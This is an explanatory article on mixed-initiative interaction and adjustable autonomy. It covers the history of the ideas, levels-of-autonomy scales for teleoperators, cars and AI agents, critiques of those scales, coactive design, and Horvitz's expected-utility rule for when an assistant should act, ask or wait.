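# Mixed-initiative systems and adjustable autonomy: how people and machines share control

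## What do "mixed initiative" and "adjustable autonomy" mean?

A mixed-initiative system is a program or robot that shares a task with a person and in which either side can take the initiative, meaning it can start the next step (a question, a proposal or an action) without waiting for the other to ask. Adjustable autonomy means that the decisions left to the machine can change during operation; a common term for this in robotics papers is sliding autonomy. Researchers in human-computer interaction, robotics, automated planning and human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) have built systems around these ideas since about 1970.

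Suppose a colleague writes in an email, "Could we talk on Thursday afternoon?" An assistant program that reads the message can put a meeting in the calendar at once, propose three o'clock and leave the booking to the user, ask whether the user wants a meeting, or wait until the user asks for help. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described a real program of this kind, LookOut, which chose what to do by weighing the probability that the user wanted help against the harm a wrong guess would do. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) classes a search engine, by contrast, as a user-initiative system, because the user always begins by typing a query and the engine only responds.

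"Mixed initiative" concerns who may start a step, while "adjustable autonomy" concerns what the machine may decide alone and whether that can change. A system can have one without the other. An assistant that may always propose a meeting but never book one has mixed initiative but fixed autonomy. A planetary rover has adjustable autonomy if its controllers let it pick its own route on easy ground but dictate every turn near a cliff, even if it never asks a question unprompted.

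### Where the ideas came from

In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues gave engineers an early list of what people and machines each do better. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, keeping large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, repeating routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing many things at once. Engineers who used the list broke a job into functions and gave each one to whichever side did it better. Several entries, including pattern perception, are now out of date because the list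 described the machines of 1951. But even an updated list would divide the work only once, at the design stage, and the better side for a function may change partway through a job.

Work on remote manipulators in the 1960s led to a different arrangement. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan at MIT studied operators who steered a distant mechanical arm through a signal delay, as someone on Earth would have to steer an arm on the Moon. The operators moved the arm a little, stopped, and waited to see the result. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, watches a machine carry out the work, and steps in when necessary.

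The term "mixed initiative" comes from teaching. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, by Jiang and Arkin, traces its first known use to Jaime Carbonell's *AI in CAI* (1970), where CAI stands for computer-assisted instruction. Conventional teaching programs then used "frames", pieces of text with questions and expected answers that a teacher had entered beforehand. Students could answer a program's questions but could not usefully ask their own, because the program held nothing outside the frames. Carbonell's program SCHOLAR, which taught geography, generated its questions and answers from a network of facts, concepts and procedures. Carbonell argued that because the same network could be used to answer students' questions, either the student or the program could ask them.

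By the 1990s, the argument had extended to office software. One camp wanted software agents that would take over a user's chores entirely, while the other wanted graphical interfaces that left every decision to the user. Allen, Horvitz and colleagues (1999), in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, proposed a compromise in which the user and the software each contribute what they do best at the most appropriate time. This is close to Fitts's principle, except that the work is divided while it is being done.

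"Adjustable autonomy" took hold in the same years among people who wrote control software for spaceflight. Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998), in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, expected the crew and ground staff of a Mars mission to depend on autonomous machinery, from rovers to life support, and to want to control it at different levels of detail depending on the situation. In 1999 David Musliner and Barney Pell chaired a symposium on agents with adjustable autonomy. Schreckenghost (1999), one of its speakers, gave a more mundane reason for the idea in *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy*. Space operations had fewer staff and better automation than before, so software was doing more of the controlling, and the remaining people needed an effective way to work with it. The two vocabularies overlapped early, since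 David Kortenkamp, a co-author of the Mars paper, had already brought "mixed initiative" into robotics in 1997, by Jiang and Arkin's account.

### Allen's four grades

James Allen, whose group at the University of Rochester built the TRAINS series of planning assistants, divided mixed initiative into four levels.

The lowest level is unsolicited reporting, in which one side volunteers information that the other has not asked for, as when the scheduling assistant announces, "Dana has just declined Thursday." People also volunteer information to machines. Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones (2002), in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation*, imagined a telephone ordering system that asks what size of pizza the caller wants. The caller answers, "I'd like a sausage pizza, please." The system records the topping, asks about size again, and later skips its question about toppings.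 Their software starts with a script of three questions (size, topping, crust) and deletes each question once the caller has supplied the answer, whatever order the answers come in. A caller can supply three facts in 13 ways: one way in a single utterance, six in two utterances and six in three. Only one of the 13 follows the system's order, and the other 12 count as mixed-initiative.

At the next level, a party may open a subdialogue, a short exchange to clarify or correct something before the main dialogue resumes. For example, a system that has not understood an answer may ask, "Do you mean this Thursday or next?" It then holds the initiative until the subdialogue ends.

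Allen's third grade is a fixed division of subtasks, in which each side leads on the parts of the job that the designers assigned to it in advance. The scheduling assistant might say, "You choose the guests; I have checked the rooms, and only one is free at three." Traum, in *Views on Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, described this division in TRAINS, a system for planning rail shipments. The user led in setting the goal, which only the user knew, and the system led in checking the plan, because it had data on travel times and obstacles on the line. The designers also had the user lead in between, when the two sides produced the plan, though nothing about railways required this.

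The highest level is negotiated initiative, where the parties decide between themselves who will lead, as when one asks, "Shall I draft the agenda, or would you rather?" Allen regarded this as the most general case, in which roles are "not determined in advance, but opportunistically negotiated" as the parties solve the problem.

These grades rank how freely the lead can pass between person and machine, not how much the machine may decide. For example, a program could negotiate over who drafts the agenda and still not be allowed to send it.

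### The dispute over "initiative"

To apply Allen's grades, an observer must be able to tell who has the initiative. Robin Cohen and colleagues examined competing theories of initiative in 1998 and found no agreed meaning. The meanings they considered included controlling the flow of a conversation, exercising a power to perform part of a task, and taking control by presenting a goal to achieve. According to Jiang and Arkin, the field still has no consensus.

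An example from Chu-Carroll and Brown's *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* illustrates the disagreement. A student tells an adviser that he wants to take a natural language processing course to meet his seminar requirement, and asks who teaches it. The adviser might answer that Dr. Smith does. She might reply that he cannot take the course because he lacks a prerequisite. Or she might tell him this and also suggest that he take distributed programming for the requirement and sit in on the natural language processing course.

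Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, assigned control by type of utterance. A statement gives control to its speaker unless it answers a question, and a question does so unless it is itself a response. A command gives control to its speaker, and a prompt such as "okay" gives it to the listener. Chu-Carroll and Brown objected that a single thread of control cannot distinguish an adviser who only refuses from one who refuses and proposes a plan. They split the concept into dialogue initiative, the lead in what the conversation is about, and task initiative, the lead in proposing what to do. Traum started from chess, where a player has the initiative when he is free to pursue his own aims and is not forced to react. Similarly, a speaker in a conversation has the initiative if she pursues her own objectives as well as responding.

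| Test of who has the initiative | Adviser names the teacher | Adviser objects | Adviser objects and proposes a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control by utterance type | Student | Adviser | Adviser |
| Dialogue initiative | Student | Adviser | Adviser |
| Task initiative | Student | Student | Adviser |
| Pursuing one's own objectives | Student | Arguable | Adviser |
| Presenting the goal | Student | Student | Student, if the goal is still to meet the requirement |

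Jiang and Arkin add a condition that can't be checked from a transcript. In their view, a team has mixed initiative only if either side has the right to step in and take the lead away from the other. If the adviser speaks up only because the student allows it, and she could never take the lead against his will, the exchange fails their test however much she says. They apply the condition to robots and find that in many supposedly mixed-initiative systems, only the person can seize control.

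Chu-Carroll and Brown labelled 1,042 turns of recorded planning dialogues in which one person played the manager and another the computer system. In about a quarter of the turns, one party held the task initiative while the other held the dialogue initiative, so a single label would have misdescribed those turns. But the finer labels were hard to apply consistently. On a sample that three people coded, agreement beyond chance (the kappa statistic, where 1 is perfect) was 0.69 for dialogue initiative and 0.57 for task initiative. By a common convention, values under 0.67 don't support even tentative conclusions. The low agreement may partly reflect the statistic itself, which is unreliable when one category dominates, and here the manager held the task initiative in 96% of turns.

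Who controls a dialogue also depends on the kind of task. Walker and Whittaker applied their rules to 1,862 turns of dialogue between experts and the people they were helping. The expert controlled 60% of turns on a financial advice radio show, 51% in software support calls, and 91% when talking an apprentice through assembling a water pump. The advice-seekers knew things about their own situation that the expert needed, while the apprentices had little to add. So a designer who wants the user to lead has to consider who has the relevant knowledge, as well as whether the interface lets the user interrupt.

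Traum asked whether a machine needs the concept of initiative at all. The 1993 version of TRAINS mostly worked without it. The system ranked its obligations to the user above its own goals, so it let the user lead whenever the user tried to, and pursued its own goals when it had no outstanding obligations. It used initiative explicitly only for turn-taking, for instance to decide whether to continue after a plain statement.

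### Ability, authority, initiative and responsibility

Much of the confusion comes from treating ability, authority, initiative and responsibility as the same thing. Ability means being able to do the task, authority is the right to decide, initiative is starting the next step unasked, and responsibility is having to answer for the outcome.

In the scheduling example, ability, authority, initiative and responsibility can easily be separated. The assistant may be able to email the whole company without having the authority to do so. Its user may give it authority to settle clashes between meetings even though it cannot tell an important meeting from a routine one. When it proposes three o'clock and waits for a yes, it has taken the initiative, but the user still has the authority to decide. If it books the wrong client into the wrong week, the user is responsible and has to apologize, even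 if she never saw the booking. Fitts's list deals only with ability. SCHOLAR was an advance in initiative, and the Mars engineers were mainly concerned with authority.

Recent work on generative AI keeps some of these distinctions. *MOSAAIC* (2025), a framework based on a review of 172 papers about people and AI systems creating things together, treats autonomy, authority and initiative as separate dimensions of control. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (2026) applies mixed initiative to the information an AI system works from. The AI may take the initiative by proposing how to organize that information, but the user keeps the authority to accept, reject, modify or override the proposal.

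Authority can also differ between parts of one job. Jiang and Arkin divide a mission into setting the goal, planning and execution, and count the phases that both the person and the robot may take over. If the person alone sets goals and plans and the robot alone executes, the count is zero and the system is not mixed-initiative, however well the two cooperate. If the count is three, either may take over any phase, including setting the goal.

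### Terms for changing and sharing control

A transfer of control is the handing of the right to make a particular decision from machine to person, or back. In shared control, the person and the machine both contribute to the same action at the same time, as when a driver and a lane-keeping system both turn the wheel. A level of automation is a step on a scale that runs from the person doing all the work to the machine doing all of it; the best-known scale has ten steps. Automation is adaptive if the machine changes its own level and adaptable if the person changes it.

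The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in someone who watches a process instead of performing it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to miss what the machine does not report. A user who stops checking her calendar because the assistant has always been right is at risk of both.

An AI agent is a system built on a learned model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Given the colleague's email, it might search both calendars, reserve a room, write to the caterer and revise the plan when the caterer declines. Many agents pause for a permission prompt, a request that the user approve one action before the agent takes it. In the older vocabulary, the agent takes the initiative at each prompt and the user keeps authority over that action.

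## Can a system's autonomy be put on a scale?

Adjusting a system's autonomy requires a way to describe its possible settings, usually a scale of numbered levels. Engineers first wrote such scales for undersea robots and later for cars and AI agents. Critics argue that people and machines rarely share a whole job at a single level, and that designers who think in levels overlook much of what determines how well the work goes.

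### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Thomas Sheridan, whose work with Ferrell on supervisory control came a decade earlier, wrote the best-known scale with William Verplank in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). An undersea teleoperator is a remotely controlled vehicle or arm, and an operator on the surface can share the work with a computer in many ways. Sheridan and Verplank put ten of these in order. The wording differs between publications, but the version that Sheridan and two colleagues printed in 2000 comes to this:

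1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
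8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts alone, ignoring the person.

The scheduling assistant could run at most of these levels. At level 4 it writes, "Thursday at three looks best." At level 5 it adds a button that books the meeting. At level 6 it books the meeting after ten minutes unless the user objects. At level 8 the user finds out about the meeting only by looking for it.

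The largest shift in authority comes between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, the computer does nothing until the person says yes. At level 6, it acts unless she vetoes in time, so a user who is away from her desk has in effect agreed. From level 7 on, she has no say before the act, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what she is told afterwards. The first half of the scale therefore tracks the right to choose, while the second half tracks the flow of information. Some systems don't fit this order, such as an assistant that might allow thirty seconds for a veto and then keep no record of what it booked. Its user can stop a booking if she is at her desk, which level 7 doesn't allow, but if she is away she learns less than she would at level 7.

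### Rating four stages separately

The ten levels mainly describe choosing and acting, but a machine may do much of the earlier work of gathering and interpreting information while leaving the choice to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer rates the automation of each stage separately, from low to high.

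Take a scheduling assistant that reads all of its user's mail, proposes a time, and books it once she agrees:

| Stage | What the assistant does | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Reads every message and both calendars unasked | High |
| Analysing it | Judges which messages propose a meeting and which free hours would suit | High |
| Choosing | Proposes three o'clock and waits for a yes | Medium |
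| Acting | Writes the calendar entry and sends the invitations | High |

On the ten-level scale this assistant is a 5, because it acts only with approval. A much simpler program would also be a 5 if it had the user find the email herself and paste it in with a list of her free hours, then proposed one time for her to approve. But only the mail-reading assistant has access to her private correspondence, and only that one can miss a meeting without her noticing. If it wrongly classes the colleague's email as small talk, it proposes nothing, so her authority over the booking doesn't protect her from the mistake in the analysis.

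Parasuraman and colleagues meant these ratings as a design tool. The designer picks a provisional level for each stage and considers how it would affect the operator's workload, awareness, complacency and skill. She then revises the levels according to how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision could do. For air traffic control, they favoured high automation in gathering and analysing information, provided that it was reliable. For risky decisions, they thought the system should at most recommend an action, which the controller could refuse. They started from the premise that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Later critics used the same premise to argue against levels in general.

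### Levels for cars and AI agents

The most widely used scale of this kind classifies driving. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, published it as J3016 in 2014 and has revised it several times. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, perhaps with the help of warnings. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the car also monitors the road, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the car can bring itself to a safe stop without help, within the conditions its makers designed it for. At Level 5 it can drive wherever a person could.

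These numbers reflect how much a system relies on a person, not how skilled it is. A Level 4 shuttle may cover only a few streets on a campus, but it ranks above a Level 2 system that can help drivers on motorways across a continent, because nobody on board the shuttle needs to be ready to take the wheel. Lawmakers need that information to decide whether a driver may look away. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's AI agents by risk, cites J3016 as a demonstration that such scales can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice.

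The framework borrows its levels from a scale designed for AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers meant it to operate without its user's involvement, and names each level after the user's role. The paper describes one agent at all five levels to show that the developer chooses the level. In each case, the agent has the same model, tools and computer, and the user makes the same request for help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

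| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggests search terms, summarizes a report on request, completes code | Runs the whole workflow; the agent acts only on command or with approval |
| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the user analyses data | Edits the plan and the agent's work, and can take over at any time |
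| L3 | Consultant | Leads the work, and asks which literature to explore and whether its references are reliable | Comments, pauses it and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| L4 | Approver | Chooses the datasets itself, and asks for passwords and a yes to the report's format | Approves or rejects, and can say beforehand which actions need approval |
| L5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report | Reads the logs and has an emergency off-switch |

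Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from ability and from agency, which they define as the capacity to act intentionally. An agent's tools can widen or restrict its agency. A program that can only do arithmetic but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has a browser and a code interpreter but regularly checks with its user has more agency and less autonomy.

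Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit a working agent with evidence of how it behaves, and would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent new tools or moving it to a new environment. To find the level, the researchers suggest an "assisted evaluation". Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no user. If it reaches a chosen pass mark, they rate it L5. If it fails, they let a user give approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes, and the help it needed determines its level.

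This test fits poorly with the claim that autonomy is independent of ability. A strong agent whose developers made it stop for advice and a weak agent that goes wrong without advice would both fail alone and pass with a consultant. Both would therefore count as L3, although only the first is at that level by design. The gaps between levels can also be smaller than they look. Feng and colleagues themselves point out that an agent that can earn money on its own after a single click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no click.

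Role names don't carry over between scales. In *Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the "consultant" is the AI, at a low level where a person turns to it for advice. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, and the agent runs the job. Lassiter and Bent, in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), found no standard definition of the word "agent" itself. They treat autonomy as one of five dimensions for comparing systems, along with others such as learning and the pursuit of goals. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) offers another five-level scale and matches each level to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's, because the levels don't correspond one to one.

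### Separating what an agent can do from what it may do

In July 2026, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil proposed rating an agent's ability and its permission on separate scales (*Separating Capability from Permission*, 2026). The ability scale runs from C1, a model that recognizes patterns when someone runs it, to C5, a system able to run entire operations. The permission scale runs from A1 to A5, with a nickname for the person's part at each level: "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". Reviewers assess ability first, and the result caps the permission they may grant. They then weigh the possible harm, whether anyone could undo it, and who would answer for it. If the risk is too high, they lower the permission level, and if it is too high even at A1, the developers must redesign the application.

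Zheng and colleagues report two systems that the company runs one level below their ability. One can take a request to "find and fix" gaps in drilling data, diagnose the cause and start a repair job, which puts it at C4. The company runs it at A3, where a supervisor approves consequential steps, because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data downstream. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can carry out tasks (C3) but may only advise (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down a well.

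The data system also shows why reviewers must rate the assembled system. Each of its component agents is only at C3, but a supervising program chains them together in a way that gives the whole system C4 ability. The company wrote these accounts of its own deployments, and they include no figures on errors or accidents. They show that reviewers can apply the two scales, but not that the scales made anything safer.

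### The case against levels

The US military had tried to use levels of autonomy as a plan for developing new machines. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. In its briefing slides, the Board recommended that the Pentagon "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". The Board still favored autonomy itself, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* quotes its call to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions".

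The Board objected that people had misread Sheridan's scale to mean that a vehicle operates at one level, that autonomy consists of handing a complete task to a computer, and that each level is a harder engineering problem than the one below. A mission consists of many functions, which change as it goes on and often run at the same time, and each can have its own division of labour. A drone might hold its altitude alone, propose a route for approval and leave the camera entirely to its operator, all in the same minute, so no single level on the scale would describe it.

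The Board wanted designers to stop using levels and instead work out who makes which decisions in each phase of a mission and at each rank of command, and set out the trade-offs. The Pentagon was still presenting this framework to industry three years later, in Bornstein (2015), *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*.

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) welcomed the advice and went further, arguing that "autonomy" mixes at least two things: self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. Early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed, because NASA feared an expensive failure and had a large team of engineers manage them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, and they call the opposite error, giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify, over-trust.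 Self-sufficiency and self-directedness are close to ability and authority, which the ExxonMobil proposal also separates thirteen years later, though it puts each back on a five-step scale.

Bradshaw and colleagues list seven objections to levels. One is that the levels are not always in order, and the ExxonMobil scale is an example. At A1 an agent carries out small tasks when a person calls on it, but at A2 it may only give advice, so moving an agent up from A1 to A2 takes away its permission to act.

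Most of the other objections concern what a level leaves out. A single number treats physical work, reasoning and teamwork as interchangeable. It also leaves out context, although a home thermostat that needs no supervision in a living room would be useless as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Levels encourage designers to think of people and machines as taking turns, when both are often active at once, and to concentrate on dividing up the work, when the harder problem may be getting them to help each other do it. David Woods, one of the co-authors, uses the term "strong silent automation" for a capable machine that gives people no idea what it is doing or will do next. Such a machine may have the right level of autonomy for its job and still be very hard to work with. Bradshaw and colleagues add that levels leave out people's need for usable and understandable technology, and offer little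 guidance to the engineers writing the software.

### The defence, and the exchange of 2018

Part of the defence of autonomy levels comes from their critics. The Board blamed the way people read Sheridan's scale, and it acknowledged that levels had helped to describe what goes on inside a system. The four-stage model of 2000 had already dropped the single rating for a whole machine, so it can describe a drone that flies itself but leaves its camera to a person. The model doesn't resolve the complaint about teamwork.

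A more serious question is whether levels predict anything. In 2018 David Kaber, who had developed a levels taxonomy with Mica Endsley in the 1990s, published a critical review that drew replies from across the field. He doubted that the evidence supported the predictions people made from levels, and argued that researchers should study the problems of real workplaces instead of artificial laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning largely agreed in their reply. They wrote that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and that the result is a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation.

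Endsley defended levels of automation in a reply titled *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*. Christopher Wickens, a co-author of the four-stage model, defended them too. The best evidence for their view is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues. Across 18 experiments, more automation improved routine performance but left people worse at coping when it failed, especially once the machine chose actions as well as analysing information. Levels therefore predict some effects on performance under controlled conditions. Kaber objected that controlled conditions are not enough, and a meta-analysis of experiments can't settle that objection.

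The two sides also have different uses in mind. A researcher who varies the automation of one function needs some way to order the conditions, and a regulator needs a label that a driver or a court can understand. A level is enough for both if it comes with a statement of which function it covers and under what conditions. But it is almost no help to an engineer deciding what to put on an operator's screen.

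### Coactive design

Some critics of autonomy scales also developed a method for engineers. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from the ways in which people and machines depend on each other. A dependency is hard if the job cannot go ahead without help, as when a robot has to move something too heavy for it. It is soft if help is optional but would improve the result, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that skill at handling soft dependencies distinguishes great teams from good ones.

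The designer breaks the job into subtasks and lists the knowledge, skills and resources that each requires. For every subtask, she picks a performer and rates it as able, unreliable, partly able or unable. She then rates each possible helper as unable to help, necessary, able to make the result more reliable, or able to make the work more efficient. She repeats this with the roles exchanged. Wherever she decides to support some form of help, she works out what each side must be able to observe, predict and direct, where directing means influencing what the other does.

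Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that Terrence Fong described in 2001. It could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. A person could judge this better, so her help would make the robot more reliable. To help, she had to see the obstacle (observe), change what the robot did by answering (direct), and be able to count on it to ask before going ahead (predict). Fong met these requirements with a handheld computer that showed her a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.

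Their own team used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Operators guided a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. In one task the robot had to pick up a hose and attach it to a spigot. Four of the subtasks came out roughly like this:

| Subtask | Robot | Operator's help | Operator must observe | Operator must predict | Operator must direct |
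|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its balance at each step | Able | Of little use, given the delay | – | – | – |
| Recognize the hose | Unable | Necessary | Live video from the robot | That the robot will plan its steps from the hose's marked position | Where the hose is, by dragging a virtual hose into place |
| Position the hand | Unreliable | Improves reliability | The arm and the region the hand can grasp | Whether the arm can reach, because a virtual arm turns red if it can't | The hand, by dragging the virtual arm |
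| Check the grip | Unable | Necessary | The hand and hose from any angle, in a 3D model | The next scripted movement, shown in advance | The script, by pausing, changing, repeating or skipping a step |

The team used the row on balance to decide where to focus its programming effort, since nobody could rescue a robot that walked badly. The row on checking the grip explained why an attempt to automate the grasp had failed. The team had recorded a successful grasp as a script and played it back, which would count as a step up on the ten-level scale. This kept failing because the robot could not tell whether it was holding the hose and the operator had no chance to check. Playing the script one step at a time let the operator see a problem but not fix it. The version that worked let the operator change, repeat or skip any step. Over five runs of the hose task, the team used 50 scripts, and half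 ran without intervention. Eight scripts failed to do their job, and the team recovered each time.

The operator used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands but had to control individual joints for the other 1%. Three of the five runs would have failed without joint control, yet a designer who looked only at how often the operator used each control might well have removed it.

The team came first of 26, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. The win is weak evidence for the method, since the team included its inventors, who may simply have been better engineers. Johnson and colleagues also grant that a creative designer could have invented the same features without it. The explanation of why the scripts failed is more persuasive, because it connects a specific failure to a row of the table. The method also takes a lot of work, since designers have to revise the table whenever the system changes,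 and the table is too complex for a regulator to use as a label.

### Human control and automation as separate axes

Coactive design leaves open whether more automation has to mean less human control. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale it does, because a machine moves up only as the person gives up some control. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejected this trade-off in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He put automation and human control on separate axes, so that a system can be high or low on either.

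An airbag has high automation and allows almost no human control, since nobody could react in time. A piano has little automation and a lot of human control, and a music box has little of either. Shneiderman focuses on systems where both are high, such as a digital camera. The camera sets the focus and exposure and steadies the image, while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment, checks the result, and can override the settings. Another of his examples is a hospital pump for pain relief. The patient presses a button for a dose, and the pump prevents an overdose.

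How independent the axes are depends on how much of the device one considers. For a single decision at a single moment, they still trade off, since either the camera sets the focus or the photographer does. The camera as a whole can score high on both axes because it makes some decisions, leaves her others, and uses automation to make her own choices more effective. Without automatic steadying, for instance, she could choose a slow exposure but would often get a blurred picture. A designer who wants a high score on both axes therefore still has to settle who makes each decision.

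## When should a machine act, ask or stay quiet?

Shneiderman had argued about who should make such decisions long before he drew his two axes. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated this before two conference audiences. Pattie Maes worked on software agents at the MIT Media Laboratory. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, see the effects of their actions at once and can reverse them.

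Shneiderman held that people can take responsibility for what a program does only if they can predict and control it. He also doubted that an agent could anticipate everything a person might notice. When his team charted about 4,700 cases of young offenders, they saw odd lines that they first took for a bug. Each line turned out to be a group of youths brought in on the same day on the same charge in a drug raid.

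Maes replied that the Web was too disorderly to chart, that most of its users had no training, and that overloaded people have to delegate. She said she would not repair her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface. Her group had built Kasbah, a marketplace where a user could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9, and sell it within two months.

The two agreed more than the billing suggested. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and wanted users to be able to bypass them. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software "below the table" if the part users saw stayed predictable. Maes also said she had picked tasks where mistakes did little harm, such as recommending a web page, because she expected it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. But neither had a method for deciding whether an agent should step in at a given moment.

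### Horvitz's rule

Horvitz supplied one in 1999. The machine estimates p, the probability that the user has a certain goal, from whatever evidence it has. It then works out the average value to the user (the expected utility) of acting, asking and doing nothing, and takes the best option. Each option can turn out two ways, so the designer needs six utilities. For the scheduling assistant, they might be these:

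| Option | User wants a meeting | User does not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −6 | 10p − 6(1 − p) = 16p − 6 |
| Ask | 7 | −1 | 7p − (1 − p) = 8p − 1 |
| Do nothing | −2 | 0 | −2p |

An unwanted booking has a value of −6 because the user has to find and delete it. Asking her has a lower value than booking if she wants the meeting, since she has to answer the question, but its value is only −1 if she doesn't want the meeting.

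Asking and doing nothing are equally good when 8p − 1 = −2p, which gives p = 0.1. Acting and asking are equally good when 16p − 6 = 8p − 1, which gives p = 0.625. The assistant should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.1, ask when p is between 0.1 and 0.625, and act when p is higher. If it couldn't ask, it would do nothing below p = 1/3 and act above it. With the option to ask, it asks between 0.1 and 1/3 where it would have done nothing, and between 1/3 and 0.625 where it would have acted.

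The switching point between any two options is C/(C + B), where C is what the bolder option loses if the goal is absent and B is what it gains if the goal is present. For acting rather than asking, C is 5 and B is 3, so the switching point is 5/8. C and B can change from minute to minute. If the user is absorbed in other work, the loss from an unwanted booking might be 14 instead of 6, and the threshold for acting would rise to about 0.81. If she is in a hurry, a missed chance to help does more harm, so the assistant should speak up at a lower p.

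A question is useful only if the answer could change what the machine does. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) connects this idea to the theory of the value of information, which goes back to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to people, using expected regret to model their choice between acting and asking a clarifying question.

### How LookOut used it

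LookOut estimated p from the text of each message the user opened. It used a support vector machine, a method that learns from labelled examples to separate two classes. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of which were relevant to the calendar. When p was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct and save.

A correct offer can still come too early, while the user is reading. Horvitz's group recorded how long people spent on a message before they turned to the calendar themselves. This time increased with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve, levelling off for long messages, and LookOut delayed its offers to match. It could also adjust the timing to an individual user by monitoring her work.

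The paper's twelve principles address four faults that Horvitz found in earlier agents:

| Fault | Principles (with Horvitz's numbering) | Example from LookOut |
|---|---|---|
| Poor guesses about the user's goals | Allow for uncertainty (2); ask about what matters (5); do less when unsure (8); remember recent exchanges (11); keep learning (12) | Shows the relevant week if it can't identify the day |
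| Neglect of costs and benefits | Automate only what adds real value (1); choose the action with the best expected value (4); make wrong guesses cheap (7) | A wrong guess still opens the calendar near the right place |
| Poor timing | Consider the user's attention (3); behave courteously (10) | Waits longer after a long message |
| Too little room for the user to steer | Make the service easy to start and stop (6); let the user refine the result (9) | An icon starts it, and "go away" dismisses it |

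Principle 7, which is to limit the harm from poor guesses, matters most to a designer who can't improve the guesses. LookOut left the user to save the appointment, so an error did little harm. When errors do less harm, a machine may reasonably act at a lower p, the probability that the user wants the action.

LookOut remained a research prototype, but in the university course slides *AI as Design Material*, Mutlu finds the same pattern in later products. Google Maps, for instance, reroutes a driver around a closed road, asks before switching to a faster route, and otherwise shows the traffic.

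### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Horvitz's group had already learned how much harm bad advice can do. In 1993 it began work on Lumière, a help system whose prototype was built for Excel users. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. Experts in another room watched a user's screen and typed advice, which the user believed came from an experimental program.

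The experts could often work out what a user was trying to do, though sometimes only after some confusion. When they guessed wrong, users took the advice seriously and began trying out features that had nothing to do with their task. The experts saw this, concluded that they had guessed right, and sent more advice of the same kind. With practice, they grew more cautious and began to phrase advice conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then...").

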